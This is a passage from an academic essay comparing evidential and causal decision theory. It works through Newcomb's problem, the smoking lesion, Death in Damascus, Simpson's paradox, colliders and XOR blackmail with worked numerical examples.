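### Would she still do it after deciding to?

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey brought self-knowledge into the theory by proposing that an agent should look for a ratifiable decision. To test a decision, she supposes that she has finally made it, works out what she would then believe about the world, and finds which act has the highest news value given those beliefs. The decision is ratifiable if that is the act she decided on.

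Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem is right about 90% of decisions, and that once a decision is made, the act that follows gives no further evidence about her forecast. The news values are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

An agent who has decided to take only the opaque box is confident that the million is there, so she would do better by taking the other box as well, and her decision isn't ratifiable. An agent who has decided to take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, but she still prefers to have the $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice.

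The smoking lesion case gives the same result if the lesion affects what people decide but not whether they carry it out. With the figures from the original case, someone who has decided to refrain is about 96% confident that she will escape cancer, and smoking would be worth 964,500 to her, compared with 963,500 for refraining. Someone who has decided to smoke is much less confident of that, but smoking is still worth 1,000 more to her than refraining, so only smoking is ratifiable.

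This test uses her decision in place of a craving, so she doesn't have to identify one. But it must be possible for her decision and her act to differ. Two entries in the table describe someone who decides on one thing and does another, perhaps because her hand slips or she loses her nerve. Jeffrey's result depends on the predictor being unable to foresee these slips.

Suppose instead that the predictor forecasts what people will actually do, slips included, and is right 90% of the time whatever they have decided. Taking one box is then worth 900,000 in both rows and taking both is worth 101,000, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. One-boxing can be ratifiable even with a less accurate predictor, because an agent who has decided on one box will endorse her decision if slipping would lower her credence in the million by more than 0.001. The answer can therefore depend on how well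 the predictor foresees slips, which descriptions of Newcomb's problem rarely mention.

In Death in Damascus, neither decision is ratifiable if Death foresees the traveller's decision but not a slip in carrying it out, since a traveller who has decided on either city would expect to be safer in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. It also cites Joyce's objection that the reasons for asking whether a decision is ratifiable are themselves causal. If he is right, an evidentialist who adopts the test is tacitly relying on causal reasoning.

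### How well does she need to know herself?

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. As Huttegger quotes him, such a person might be moved by something other than her beliefs and desires, or be unable to tell exactly how strong they are. Brad Armendt and David Papineau agreed that screening off doesn't always make the two theories agree.

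Given the stakes in the smoking case, the problem returns if the agent is even slightly unsure of her motives. Suppose she is 99% sure that what she feels is the craving. Refraining would be some evidence that she was mistaken, since people without the craving usually don't smoke. Her credence that she will get cancer is about 2.2 percentage points lower if she refrains than if she smokes, which is 22 times the difference needed to make her refrain under EDT. With the proportions in the table above, she would have to be about 99.96% sure of her craving before she should smoke under EDT. If smoking were worth 50,000 to her instead of 1,000, 99% would be enough.

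She may even have a reason not to examine her feelings. If she examines them, she will smoke whatever she finds, and her prospects average 795,000, assuming that she would enjoy smoking with or without the craving. If she doesn't examine them and refrains, the news value is about 906,000. So EDT implies that she should not examine them unless doing so is itself a good sign, just as it implies that she should pay £100,000 not to learn what is in the opaque box. She may not have this option, because a strong craving is hard to overlook. But if she could find the relevant motive only by careful reflection, she would have a reason under EDT to avoid the reflection that the tickle defence requires.

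Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is demanding too, since a causal decision theorist has to distinguish and weigh all the relevant causal relations, which is also more than most people can do. He argues that to find out which theory is better, we should compare how each would guide an agent able to follow it. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that having access to one's beliefs doesn't require being able to put them into words.

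That is a fair reply if the aim is to compare ideal agents, but it doesn't help the person who is 99% sure of her craving and wants to know what to do. She can do both calculations, and they give her different answers.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT that requires less self-knowledge. The agent picks out a feature that is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them, and holds it fixed as a hypothesis. If that feature is the lesion, smoking is better by 1,000 whether she supposes she has it or not, so she doesn't need to be able to identify her craving. But she has to know that the lesion is causally independent of her smoking, so this version needs the concept of cause that Jeffrey left out.

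### When the cause affects the reasoning

The tickle defence has more trouble with Neal's lesion, which makes people smoke by changing the rule they use to make decisions. To answer Ahmed's objection that a realistic lesion would also affect people who had never heard of it, Neal describes a case in which everybody knows the statistics.

In Neal's story, everyone wants to smoke, but they want to avoid cancer much more. At first, they all wrongly believe that smokers get more cancer, though not because they smoke. Some of them smoke and some don't. Researchers later discover that smokers really do get more cancer, and a randomized trial shows that smoking is harmless. Interviews show that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires. Neal thinks the only explanation left is that something makes people more likely both to get cancer and to use a decision rule that tells them to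 smoke.

Eells argued that if two rational agents have the same beliefs and desires, a lesion in one of them can't change which act she judges correct. Neal replies that this assumes nobody has made a mistake about decision theory. Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so some of them must be mistaken, however hard they have tried to be rational.

A causal model shows what Eells's assumption excludes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds two variables to the graph of the smoking case, one for the agent's decision theory and one for her beliefs about how the world works. If everyone follows either EDT or CDT, these two variables determine what each person does, so the lesion can affect smoking only by affecting one of them. If it affects neither, it can influence smoking only in people who follow some other rule. An evidentialist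 who knows this has good reason to doubt that the statistics apply to her.

She might try to extend the tickle defence to Neal's lesion. If she knows that she follows EDT, she already has evidence that she lacks the lesion, and perhaps smoking wouldn't change that. But then followers of EDT who reason this far will smoke, just as followers of CDT do, so the non-smokers must be people who stopped reasoning earlier or reasoned differently. She would need to know in advance how her reasoning will end to screen off her act, and she normally learns that by deciding. This supports Neal's claim that she has no informative tickle before she chooses.

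Neal thinks that she should smoke. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem to us to choose rationally get cancer more often than people who don't, which could happen if some gene affected both reasoning and health. He thinks we still wouldn't expect to avoid cancer by acting in a way we thought irrational. He admits that this argument relies on an intuition that an evidentialist may not share.

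### An unwelcome pair of boxes

Newcomb's problem is more like Neal's lesion than the ordinary lesion. Everyone who faces the boxes wants money and believes the same things about how the predictor works. Neal points out that any difference in their choices must therefore come from the rules they follow or from how well they apply them. If so, an agent can know all about her beliefs and desires and still not know what the predictor expected her to do.

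A tickle defence that works for the smoking problem but not for Newcomb's problem is bad for Eells, who wanted it to apply to both. It suits evidentialists who want to smoke and take one box. They can say that the smoker learns all she needs to know from her craving, while the agent in Newcomb's problem has no comparable way to learn what is in the opaque box. Ahmed, for example, defends EDT on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer, and he would lose that argument if EDT told every reflective agent to take both boxes.

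Anyone who takes this position has to address Neal's lesion, where there is also no craving to notice. The consistent answer seems to be to refrain, which many people will find as hard to accept as in the original case. Ahmed avoids the question by denying that such a lesion is possible. But Neal notes that Ahmed, when discussing the prisoner's dilemma, argued that a common cause could undermine the tickle defence by affecting how people deliberate.

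Eells welcomed two-boxing as a result because he accepted that causal decision theorists had the right answers and wanted to show that Jeffrey's simpler theory could reach them. Jordan Howard Sobel, a causal decision theorist, objected that even where EDT gives the right recommendation, it doesn't give it for the right reasons.

### Thinking it over

Eells and Jeffrey both assumed that an agent would know her own mind by the end of deliberation, but they said little about how she would get there. Brian Skyrms tried to describe the process mathematically in the early 1980s. In his model, an agent has a credence p that she will take both boxes. She becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher news value. As p changes, so does her evidence about the opaque box, and she recalculates the news values.

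Let the gap be the difference between her credence in the million given that she takes one box and her credence in it given that she takes both. Then:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = gap × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The two acts are equally good when the gap is 0.001. If the gap starts at 0.8 and deliberation never changes it, she becomes more and more confident that she will take one box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of what she will do, whichever act that is.

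Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p). If she starts undecided, p is 0.5 and the gap is 0.8, so taking one box looks far better and p falls. When p reaches about 0.0003, the gap is down to 0.001 and neither act looks better. If p fell further, taking both boxes would look better and p would rise. So p stays there, and she is almost certain that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she starts with p above about 0.9997.

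Skyrms had shown that, on these assumptions, deliberation would not reliably lead an evidentialist to two-boxing. Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide, and so avoids lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that how much someone hurries or procrastinates isn't part of her evidential preferences about the acts, so an evidentialist who needs urgency has adopted a new theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead her to take both boxes rather than one.

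Huttegger changes a different part of the model. He sees no reason why the gap should close only when the agent is nearly certain what she will do, since she can learn about her motives while she is still undecided. So he lets the gap shrink for as long as she deliberates, whatever the value of p, and assumes that it stays closed once it closes.

Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of thought. At first she leans further towards taking one box. After ten rounds, the gap is below 0.001, so taking both boxes looks better and she starts to lean that way. If she keeps thinking, she becomes certain that she will take both. This happens wherever she starts, and also if the gap shrinks at a different rate. But if she had to choose after five rounds, she would probably take one box.

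In Skyrms's model, the agent stops deliberating when the two acts have the same news value. Huttegger argues that she has no good reason to stop there, because her act is still correlated with the contents of the box and more thought might tell her something useful. If more thought weakened that correlation even slightly, the tie would break in favour of taking both boxes.

This makes a good case that evidential deliberation can lead to two-boxing, but only if thinking closes the gap. Huttegger assumes that it does, and he is clear that it won't always. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by reflection, so even after examining herself she may think that the forecast is likely to match her choice. Since the gap has to fall to 0.001, she would have to conclude that, given everything she now knows about herself, the predictor's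 accuracy is at most 50.05%. It isn't obvious why she should conclude this if the predictor has been right 90% of the time about people who examined themselves just as carefully.

Huttegger says that someone in this position doesn't expect to act with integrity, which he defines as choosing only on the basis of her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she considers correct. She believes that hidden factors will also influence her choice. He thinks the theories conflict only for agents who doubt their own effectiveness in this way. He also applies Sobel's complaint to causal decision theorists. A causal decision theorist in the same position will take both boxes, but she too will believe that something other than her reasons is influencing her choice, so she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

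This restricts the conflict less than it might seem to. Neal's lesion can affect which rule an agent considers correct. If she then chooses only from her credences, her utilities and that rule, she meets Huttegger's definition of integrity, but her act can still be a sign of the lesion.

### Back to Damascus

Khan replied to Huttegger in 2023 by applying his model to Death in Damascus. In her version, the traveller is called Tereza. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Let x be her credence that Death will be in Aleppo if she stays in Damascus, and y her credence that Death will be in Aleppo if she flees there. The news values are:

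V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

Under EDT, she should stay if x + y is greater than 0.9 and flee if it is less. As she deliberates in Huttegger's way, x and y move towards each other until her choice is no longer evidence about where Death will be.

Khan thinks the most plausible assumption is that x and y move by equal amounts in opposite directions, because Tereza has no reason to trust one of her starting credences more than the other. Their sum then stays the same, and so does the difference between the two news values. However long she thinks about her motives, she ends up with the act that looked better at the start. If Death is 99% accurate about both people who stay and people who flee, then x is 0.01 and y is 0.99. Their sum is 1, so she stays. If Death is only 80% accurate about people who flee, y falls to 0.8 and the sum to 0.81, so she flees.

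In Newcomb's problem, the comparison between the two options depends on the difference between two credences, and deliberation reduces that difference. In Death in Damascus, the comparison depends on their sum, which deliberation does not change. Khan proves that the same contrast holds for any payoffs with the basic structure of these two problems. This explains why Huttegger can leave the details of his model open in one case but not in the other.

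A causal decision theorist in Tereza's position who has a suitable chance device may flee with a probability a little below one half. An evidentialist could reach the same probability in Huttegger's model, but unless she started at exactly the right place, x and y would have to move by unequal amounts, and their speed would have to match how fast she changed her mind about what to do. Khan considers this too contrived to count as a reconciliation.

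Her result is a problem for anyone who hoped that self-knowledge would make the two theories equivalent. Whether it is a problem for EDT depends on which theory is right about these cases. An evidentialist may think Tereza should save herself the journey when Death is equally accurate about both cities. If so, they will be glad that no amount of reflection changes the advice.

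## Can conditioning on enough facts replace knowledge of causes?

An agent who knows every common cause of her act and its outcome, and conditions on all of them, will rank her options as a causal decision theorist would. Some evidentialists conclude that people who confuse correlation with causation lack evidence, and that their decision rule is sound. But the agent may be unable to observe a common cause, and conditioning on the wrong fact can create a correlation where there was none. She seems to need knowledge of causes to choose which facts to condition on, although an evidentialist can reply that her credences already reflect what she knows about causes.

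### The farmer and the sprinklers

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends EDT with a story about a farmer who wants rain for his crops. Rain is more likely if his lawn is wet, and turning on the sprinklers will certainly wet it. Critics say a farmer who followed EDT would turn on the sprinklers in the hope of rain.

One reply is that this doesn't follow. A die that lands on 2 has landed on an even number, and an even number raises the probability of a 4 from 1/6 to 1/3, but a die that lands on 2 has not landed on 4. The farmer's decision depends on how likely rain is given that he turns on the sprinklers. If he has used them before, he will have noticed that it rains no more often on those days, so he has no reason under EDT to turn them on. If he knew only the two correlations, turning them on would be a reasonable guess.

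One commenter in the discussion objected that EDT can't express the difference between observing and intervening. People who wear Olympic gold medals for sprinting tend to run fast, but putting on a medal won't make you faster. Another commenter answered that deciding to put on a medal is also an event with its own probabilities, and that given this decision, the medal is no sign of speed.

This answer uses no concept of cause, and it works as long as fast runners are no more likely than slow ones to make such a decision. In the smoking lesion case, the hidden cause influences the decision itself, so the agent needs to know more. Observing her own motives may be enough, but if she can't observe them, she needs to know about the common cause.

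### A vaccine that looks harmful

The same discussion contains an example of Simpson's paradox, the reversal also found in the smoking lesion. A vaccine reduces the risk of infection for everyone, but people at high risk are much more likely to get vaccinated. With figures that a second commenter corrected, a population of 20,000 looks like this:

| | Vaccinated | Infected | Unvaccinated | Infected |
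|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,700 | 510 (30%) | 2,300 | 920 (40%) |
| Low risk | 300 | 27 (9%) | 15,700 | 1,727 (11%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 537 (26.9%) | 18,000 | 2,647 (14.7%) |

Suppose escaping infection is worth 100 and nothing else matters. Under EDT, an agent who knows only the bottom row should refuse the vaccine, because vaccination has a news value of about 73 and refusal about 85. If she learns she is at high risk, vaccination is worth 70 and refusal 60. If she learns she is at low risk, the values are 91 and 89. So under EDT, she should get vaccinated once she knows her group, whichever it is.

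For the causal calculation, she keeps the share of high-risk people at 20% for both acts:

P(infection | do(vaccinate)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.132

P(infection | do(refuse)) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.168

Vaccination is then worth 86.8 and refusal 83.2. If risk group is the only common cause of vaccination and infection, conditioning on the group gives the same ranking as an intervention.

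It is less clear what a parent should do if she doesn't know her child's group. The commenter who corrected the figures thought the parent should use the 20% share for both acts, as in the causal calculation. An evidentialist can justify this without mentioning interventions. People in the table got vaccinated because they knew they were at high risk. A parent who doesn't know her child's group can't choose for that reason, so her choice is no evidence about the group.

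The post's author took a harder line. He thought that someone who knew only the figures in the table should refuse the vaccine, and should even commit in advance to refusing it after she finds out which group her child is in. This is consistent, but it binds her to reject the vaccine when she knows she will want it whatever she learns.

### When nobody recorded the cause

Conditioning on a common cause requires knowing whether it is present. In another example, a doctor gives a drug mainly to the sickest patients. Patients who take it may die more often than those who don't, as happens with HIV drugs, even if the drug saves lives. A second doctor who has the records can compare patients with the same symptoms, and following EDT will then usually lead her to a good decision.

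But suppose the first doctor also gave the drug more often to patients who looked frail, and didn't write down how frail they looked. Among patients with the same recorded symptoms, those who got the drug will still tend to be frailer, so the drug may still look harmful. The second doctor can't correct for this by conditioning on more of the record. She could observe frailty in her own patients, but she would have no figures on how the drug affected frail patients in the past.

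A randomized trial would help, because the coin toss that decides who gets the drug is unrelated to frailty. The trial's results are evidence, so someone who follows EDT can use them. She still has to judge whether results from patients assigned by coin toss apply to a choice she makes for her own reasons.

### One table and two stories

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* asks how anyone could know that the vaccine doesn't move people from one risk group to the other. Suppose the vaccine weakens many people's immune systems and so puts them at high risk. Vaccination would then be the reason that 85% of vaccinated people are at high risk, compared with about 13% of everyone else.

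Every number in the table can stay the same under this story, but the vaccine is now harmful. It raises the chance of infection from 14.7% to 26.9%, so the bottom row gives the right comparison. Comparing people within each group misses most of the harm, which comes from the vaccine moving people into the high-risk group. An agent who looked only at the table couldn't tell whether to condition on risk group.

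Statistical methods can extract causal conclusions from data only with the help of causal assumptions, a point one commenter sums up as "no causes in, no causes out". Pearl uses causal diagrams to make those assumptions explicit and to show whether they are enough to estimate the quantity one wants. In one of his examples, farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms. An investigator can assume that the fumigant doesn't affect how the surviving eelworms grow, because it is active for only a short time. She relies here on what she knows about fumigants, which she couldn't have learned from a table of eelworm counts.

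Someone who has seen the vaccine tested in a trial might know which story is true without a theory of causation. In the first story, people assigned to the vaccine would get infected less often than the others, and in the second, more often. So evidence can distinguish the stories, but it has to include more than the table.

### Conditioning on a common effect

Conditioning on extra facts can also mislead. Suppose a dietary supplement has no effect on a certain illness, and 10% of people have the illness whether or not they take the supplement. Everyone with the illness goes to a clinic. The supplement sometimes upsets people's stomachs, so 150 of the 450 healthy people who take it also go, compared with 50 of the 450 healthy people who don't.

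| | People | Ill | At the clinic | Share of clinic patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the supplement | 500 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Don't take it | 500 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

Among clinic patients, the supplement seems to halve the risk of illness. Both the supplement and the illness can lead people to visit the clinic, which makes the visit a common effect, or what statisticians call a collider. If a patient takes the supplement, it might have upset her stomach and led to her visit, so she is less likely to have the illness. The supplement and the illness are independent in the whole population, and conditioning on the clinic visit creates the correlation.

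Averaging over the groups gave the right answer for the vaccine, but it gives the wrong one here. Nobody who stays away from the clinic is ill, and 30% of the population goes there. The average illness rate is therefore 0.3 × 25% = 7.5% for people who take the supplement and 0.3 × 50% = 15% for people who don't, but the true rate is 10% for both.

Pearl and the statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed about a related case, which Gelman discussed in *More on Pearl’s and Rubin’s frameworks for causal inference*. Researchers want to know the average effect of smoking and have separate data on people who wear seat belts and people who don't. Pearl warned that analysing each group separately may fail if the data don't determine the effect within each group. Gelman thought Pearl was missing the point, since researchers can estimate the effect in each group and then average the estimates. That works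 if the group estimates are sound. In the clinic example they aren't, and to correct them a researcher would have to know how people ended up at the clinic.

This problem can affect agents as well as researchers, even though an agent doesn't normally observe the effects of her act before she chooses. She might rely on a study of clinic patients, or a predictor might tell her about an effect in advance. A predictor does this to Mary, who loses money on baseball by following EDT. Whether she wins her bet depends on which team she backs and which team wins the game. Before the predictor speaks, her bet is no evidence about the game, and under EDT she should back the Yankees. Once she hears that she will win her bet, backing either team makes her certain that it will win the game. She does worse because she conditions on the announcement, even though it is true and relevant.

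Conditioning on more facts would help someone in the clinic's waiting room who has never taken the supplement and wonders whether to start. She should condition on not having taken it. Half of the people like her are ill, and starting tomorrow won't change the reason she came today. She can work this out without the word "cause", but she has to notice that taking the supplement can't explain a visit that came before it.

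### Smoking, and making oneself smoke

An evidentialist can accept that people use causal knowledge to form their credences and still deny that they need it again when they choose. If the parent knows that her choice reveals nothing about her child's group, her credence that the child will get infected, given vaccination, is already 13.2%. Another forum post, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, asks whether causal theorists are trying to make better predictions than their own conditional probabilities give them.

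Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of the debate between evidential and causal decision theorists is misplaced, because it depends on which event the agent conditions on. She can condition on the event that she smokes or on an action that makes her smoke. The causal graph represents this action as an added point with an arrow into smoking. With this action, she smokes whether or not she has the lesion, and the action has no connection with the lesion. So an agent who conditions on such actions can use Jeffrey's formula and reach the causal answer, which is to smoke.

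Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether agents should regard their own choices as interventions, and EDT and CDT still disagree about agents who are unsure whether their choices are interventions. Using the earlier figures for the smoking lesion, suppose the smoker is 99% sure that her choice is an intervention but thinks there is a 1% chance that the lesion influences it in the usual way. Suppose also that she is equally likely to smoke in either case. Her credence that she will get cancer is then about 0.211 if she smokes and 0.204 if she refrains. The two acts would be equally good if the difference were 0.001, but it is more than six times that, so under EDT she should refrain. Under EDT she should smoke only if she is more than about 99.85% sure that she is intervening. Under CDT she should smoke however unsure she is.

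Pearl treats an intervention as producing a new probability distribution, not as one more event to condition on. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, similarly explains that conditioning takes the distribution as given, while intervening changes it. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that the probabilities that result from an intervention can still be regarded as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. His argument starts from a causal model, however, so it offers little help to anyone who wants to do without one.

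Pearl and others have endorsed Glymour and Meek's suggestion that causal models offer a new way to formulate CDT. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz finds three problems with this suggestion and thinks that fixing them leads more or less back to the theories of Lewis and Skyrms.

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) objects that the debate becomes trivial if evidentialists may use any causal reasoning to form their credences. They could simply stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking equals the probability of cancer given do(smoking), and EDT would then agree with CDT about the smoking lesion case.

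But an agent can't simply choose her credences. If she believes that the lesion influences choices like hers, and she has no other evidence about whether she has it, her smoking is a sign that she does. She infers this from her causal knowledge. The two theories therefore still conflict, even if EDT lets her use any amount of causal reasoning to form her beliefs.

The drawback of the evidentialist's reply is that a person may have to think about causes all the time to use Jeffrey's formula well, even though the formula contains no concept of cause. This drawback would be small if causation were a convenient shorthand for facts about conditional probability, as the writer who gave the sprinkler example believes. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that theories which explain causation through probabilities can't satisfactorily account for the success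 of causal inference. If he is right, an agent who uses causal knowledge is relying on more than a summary of correlations.

### Leaving the computer alone

Vassend thinks there are also decisions in which conditioning on confounders can't make EDT imitate causal reasoning, because there are no confounders. Your computer works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should obviously leave it alone, and he thinks the reason lies in two claims:

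1. Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
2. Trying to fix it will lower that probability.

He also describes a simple system, which we can picture as a machine with two switches that works only when both are in the same position. The first switch is equally likely to be up or down. Suppose the second normally follows it 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. If you set the second switch by hand, it no longer follows the first, and the machine works only 50% of the time whichever position you choose.

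A causal decision theorist can accept both claims. Leaving the machine alone changes nothing in the graph, so the probability stays at 0.9. Setting the switch deletes an arrow, which lowers the probability to 0.5. Vassend thinks most causal theorists who use such graphs have overlooked this kind of case because they treat every decision as an intervention, even though a person can also decide not to intervene.

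Under EDT, the probability that the machine works must be the average of the probabilities that it works given each act, weighted by how likely each act is. Here those probabilities are 0.9 if you leave the machine alone and 0.5 if you set the switch. If you think there is a 20% chance that you will set the switch, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving the machine alone then raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, which contradicts the first claim. Changing the 20% to another figure doesn't help, because an average can't equal its highest member if a lower one has any weight.

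Vassend requires only that some assignment of probabilities to people's own acts would fit their other credences, not that people actually make one. An assignment on which you are certain to leave the machine alone fits both claims, because the lower figures then have no weight and the average is 0.9. Vassend's attempted proof that no assignment fits both claims fails in this case because it multiplies a strict inequality by a probability that may be zero. (He treats conditional probabilities as basic, so they exist even for acts that have no chance of happening.) His argument does show that someone who thinks she might interfere can't accept both claims under EDT.

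It isn't obvious that she should want to. If there is some chance that she will take a screwdriver to her computer, it is good news that she won't. EDT also gives the right advice, because leaving the computer alone has the highest news value.

Vassend anticipates this response and objects that you then can't form a view about the computer without considering your own plans, which he finds strange. Suppose the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks. He thinks your credence that it will work next week should be about 2/3, to match its record. Under EDT, your credence has to be lower if there is some chance that you will try to fix it.

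But the record comes from weeks in which you left the computer alone. If you are an evidentialist, you can use it to set your credence that the computer will work given that you leave it alone, without any view about what you plan to do. You need a view about your plans only to predict what will happen next week all things considered, and anyone making that prediction, including a causal theorist, should take the screwdriver into account.

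Vassend also argues that people in this position often have no precise probabilities and must reason directly from the two claims. But they could reason just as well from the claim that the computer is more likely to work if they leave it alone than if they don't. The causal theorist can still say that her version explains why this is so, but that doesn't give a case in which someone who follows EDT does the wrong thing.

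### A causal theory that turns into EDT

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed in 2011 to combine causal and conditional reasoning in one rule. She wanted a theory under which the agent should smoke in the lesion case but Paul shouldn't press Egan's button that kills all psychopaths. The agent weights each possible outcome by the probability, on the assumption that she does the act, that the act will bring it about. If A → C means that act A causally influences outcome C, the value of the act is:

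Σ P(A → C | A) · v(C), summing over the outcomes C

Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that this rule always gives the same values as EDT. He uses Edgington's own version of the smoking case, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Cancer shortens life, and its probability is 60% for those who smoke and 20% for those who quit. The outcomes are worth:

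| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | 11 |
| Quit | 0 | 10 |

Edgington calculated that smoking is worth 11 and quitting 0. She reasoned that smoking has no chance of causing a short life, so she gave full weight to a long life with smoking. Quitting has no chance of causing a long life, so she gave full weight to a short life without smoking. This treats everyone who quits as certain to die early. The results also depend on which part of an outcome we ask about. If we ask whether smoking causes a long life, the same method makes smoking worth 1. Mohajeri reports that Edgington agreed, in an email, that the method "is not a proper way of averaging the values".

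To apply the rule as stated, one has to ask whether smoking influences the whole outcome, such as a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking causes the pleasure, so Mohajeri thinks it counts as influencing the outcome whenever that outcome occurs. The weights are then just the conditional probabilities:

Smoke: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quit: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

The agent should therefore quit, as under EDT. The values would be exactly the same if smoking did cause cancer.

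Mohajeri generalises this by describing every outcome in enough detail to include something the act causes, even something the agent doesn't care about. If adding such details can't change an act's value, the rule agrees with EDT in every decision where the acts influence the world in some way.

One might object that smoking can bring about pleasure without bringing about a short life with pleasure. Mohajeri has a second argument that avoids this objection. If an act A occurs and brings about an outcome C, then C occurs, so Edgington's weight, P(A → C | A), can't be higher than Jeffrey's, P(C | A). Jeffrey's weights add up to 1, so if any of Edgington's were lower, hers would add up to less than 1, and the result wouldn't be an average of the outcomes' values. So either her weights are the same as Jeffrey's, or her rule gives no proper expected value. Mohajeri concludes that the rule may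 be unable to assign a value to an act that might have no influence on anything, although EDT can.

Edgington's rule mentions causes, but like Jeffrey's, it uses probabilities conditional on the act. If she used unconditional probabilities, as Lewis does, she could tell the agent to smoke, but she would then be accepting causal decision theory, which Egan's button case was meant to refute.

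## Where does the theory still go wrong when the agent knows itself?

An evidential agent that knows itself still goes wrong when something it has observed, such as a letter or a coloured light, makes its act evidence of an outcome it can't affect. The defence from self-knowledge depends on finding a hidden motive behind the correlation, and in these cases no hidden motive produces it. The agent then pays for good news, although before the observation it would have preferred to be an agent that doesn't pay. Evidentialists can reply that it should have settled on a policy in advance, but doing so changes the theory considerably.

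### A letter about a scandal

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent that has become rich by trading shares. It has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and it gives a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She also finds out whether there is a scandal. She then writes to the agent to ask for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

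- There is a scandal.
- The agent will pay if it gets the letter.

The letter explains the whole arrangement but doesn't reveal which statement is true. The case is now called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, the second statement is true, so there is no scandal and the agent loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying.

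Yet paying does nothing about the scandal, which has either happened or not. Under CDT the agent should refuse, and functional decision theory gives the same answer. The cost of paying is clearest if we include the cases in which no letter comes:

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No letter, loses 150 | Letter, loses 100 | 100.2 |
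| Agent that would refuse | Letter, loses 150 | No letter, loses 0 | 0.6 |

Losses are in millions of dollars. The two kinds of agent suffer scandals equally often, but the one that would pay also hands over $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always.

Among agents who get the letter, those who pay lose less, as an evidentialist can point out. But agents who would pay get the letter 249 times as often as those who wouldn't, and they get most of those letters because they would pay.

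The case works only if the predictor is extremely accurate. Suppose the researcher is right 99% of the time and her mistakes have nothing to do with the scandal. Of 100,000 agents who would refuse, 400 face a scandal, and 396 of these get the letter. Another 996 get it by mistake when there is no scandal. An agent that gets the letter and refuses should therefore think a scandal is only about 28% likely, which gives an expected loss of $43 million, so under EDT it should refuse. Under EDT, the agent should pay only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. The threshold is this high because scandals are rare. If a scandal had a 50% chance, accuracy above five in six would be enough.

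### Why knowing its motives doesn't help

Eells's defence applies when the act and the outcome have a common cause, and that cause influences the act through beliefs and desires the agent knows about. The trading agent's motives have no such connection with the scandal. Before the letter comes, the agent's credence in a scandal is 0.4%, whatever it expects to do.

The letter creates the correlation. It is a common effect of the scandal and of the agent's disposition to pay, like the clinic visit that made a useless supplement look protective. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and L the arrival of the letter. Then:

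P(scandal | T & L & pay) = 0

P(scandal | T & L & refuse) = 1

Both equations follow from the researcher's rule for sending letters, so nothing the agent could discover about its beliefs and desires would make the two probabilities equal.

Knowing the forecast would help more, because refusing would then be better whichever forecast the researcher had made. If the agent knew that she expected it to pay, the letter would prove that there was no scandal, and it could keep its money. If it knew that she expected it to refuse, the letter would prove that there was a scandal, and paying would only add to the loss. But the forecast depends on how the agent's own deliberation ends, so introspection can reveal the forecast only if it also reveals the decision. An agent already certain that it will pay can't condition on refusing in the ordinary way, because refusing has probability zero. To consider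 refusing, it would have to imagine a malfunction, such as one caused by a cosmic ray.

As in Newcomb's problem, Jeffrey's test of ratifiability helps only if the predictor can't foresee when the agent will fail to carry out its decision. In that case, an agent that has decided to pay believes there is no scandal, so it would save $100 million if it failed to pay. Paying is then not ratifiable, and refusing is. But Soares and Fallenstein's researcher forecasts whether the agent will actually pay. If she foresees such failures as well, an agent that decided to pay but refused by accident would still have to conclude that there was a scandal, so its decision to pay passes the test.

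### Paying to make a warning less reliable

Some people will distrust any case that needs a perfect predictor. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case in which the agent only has to predict himself.

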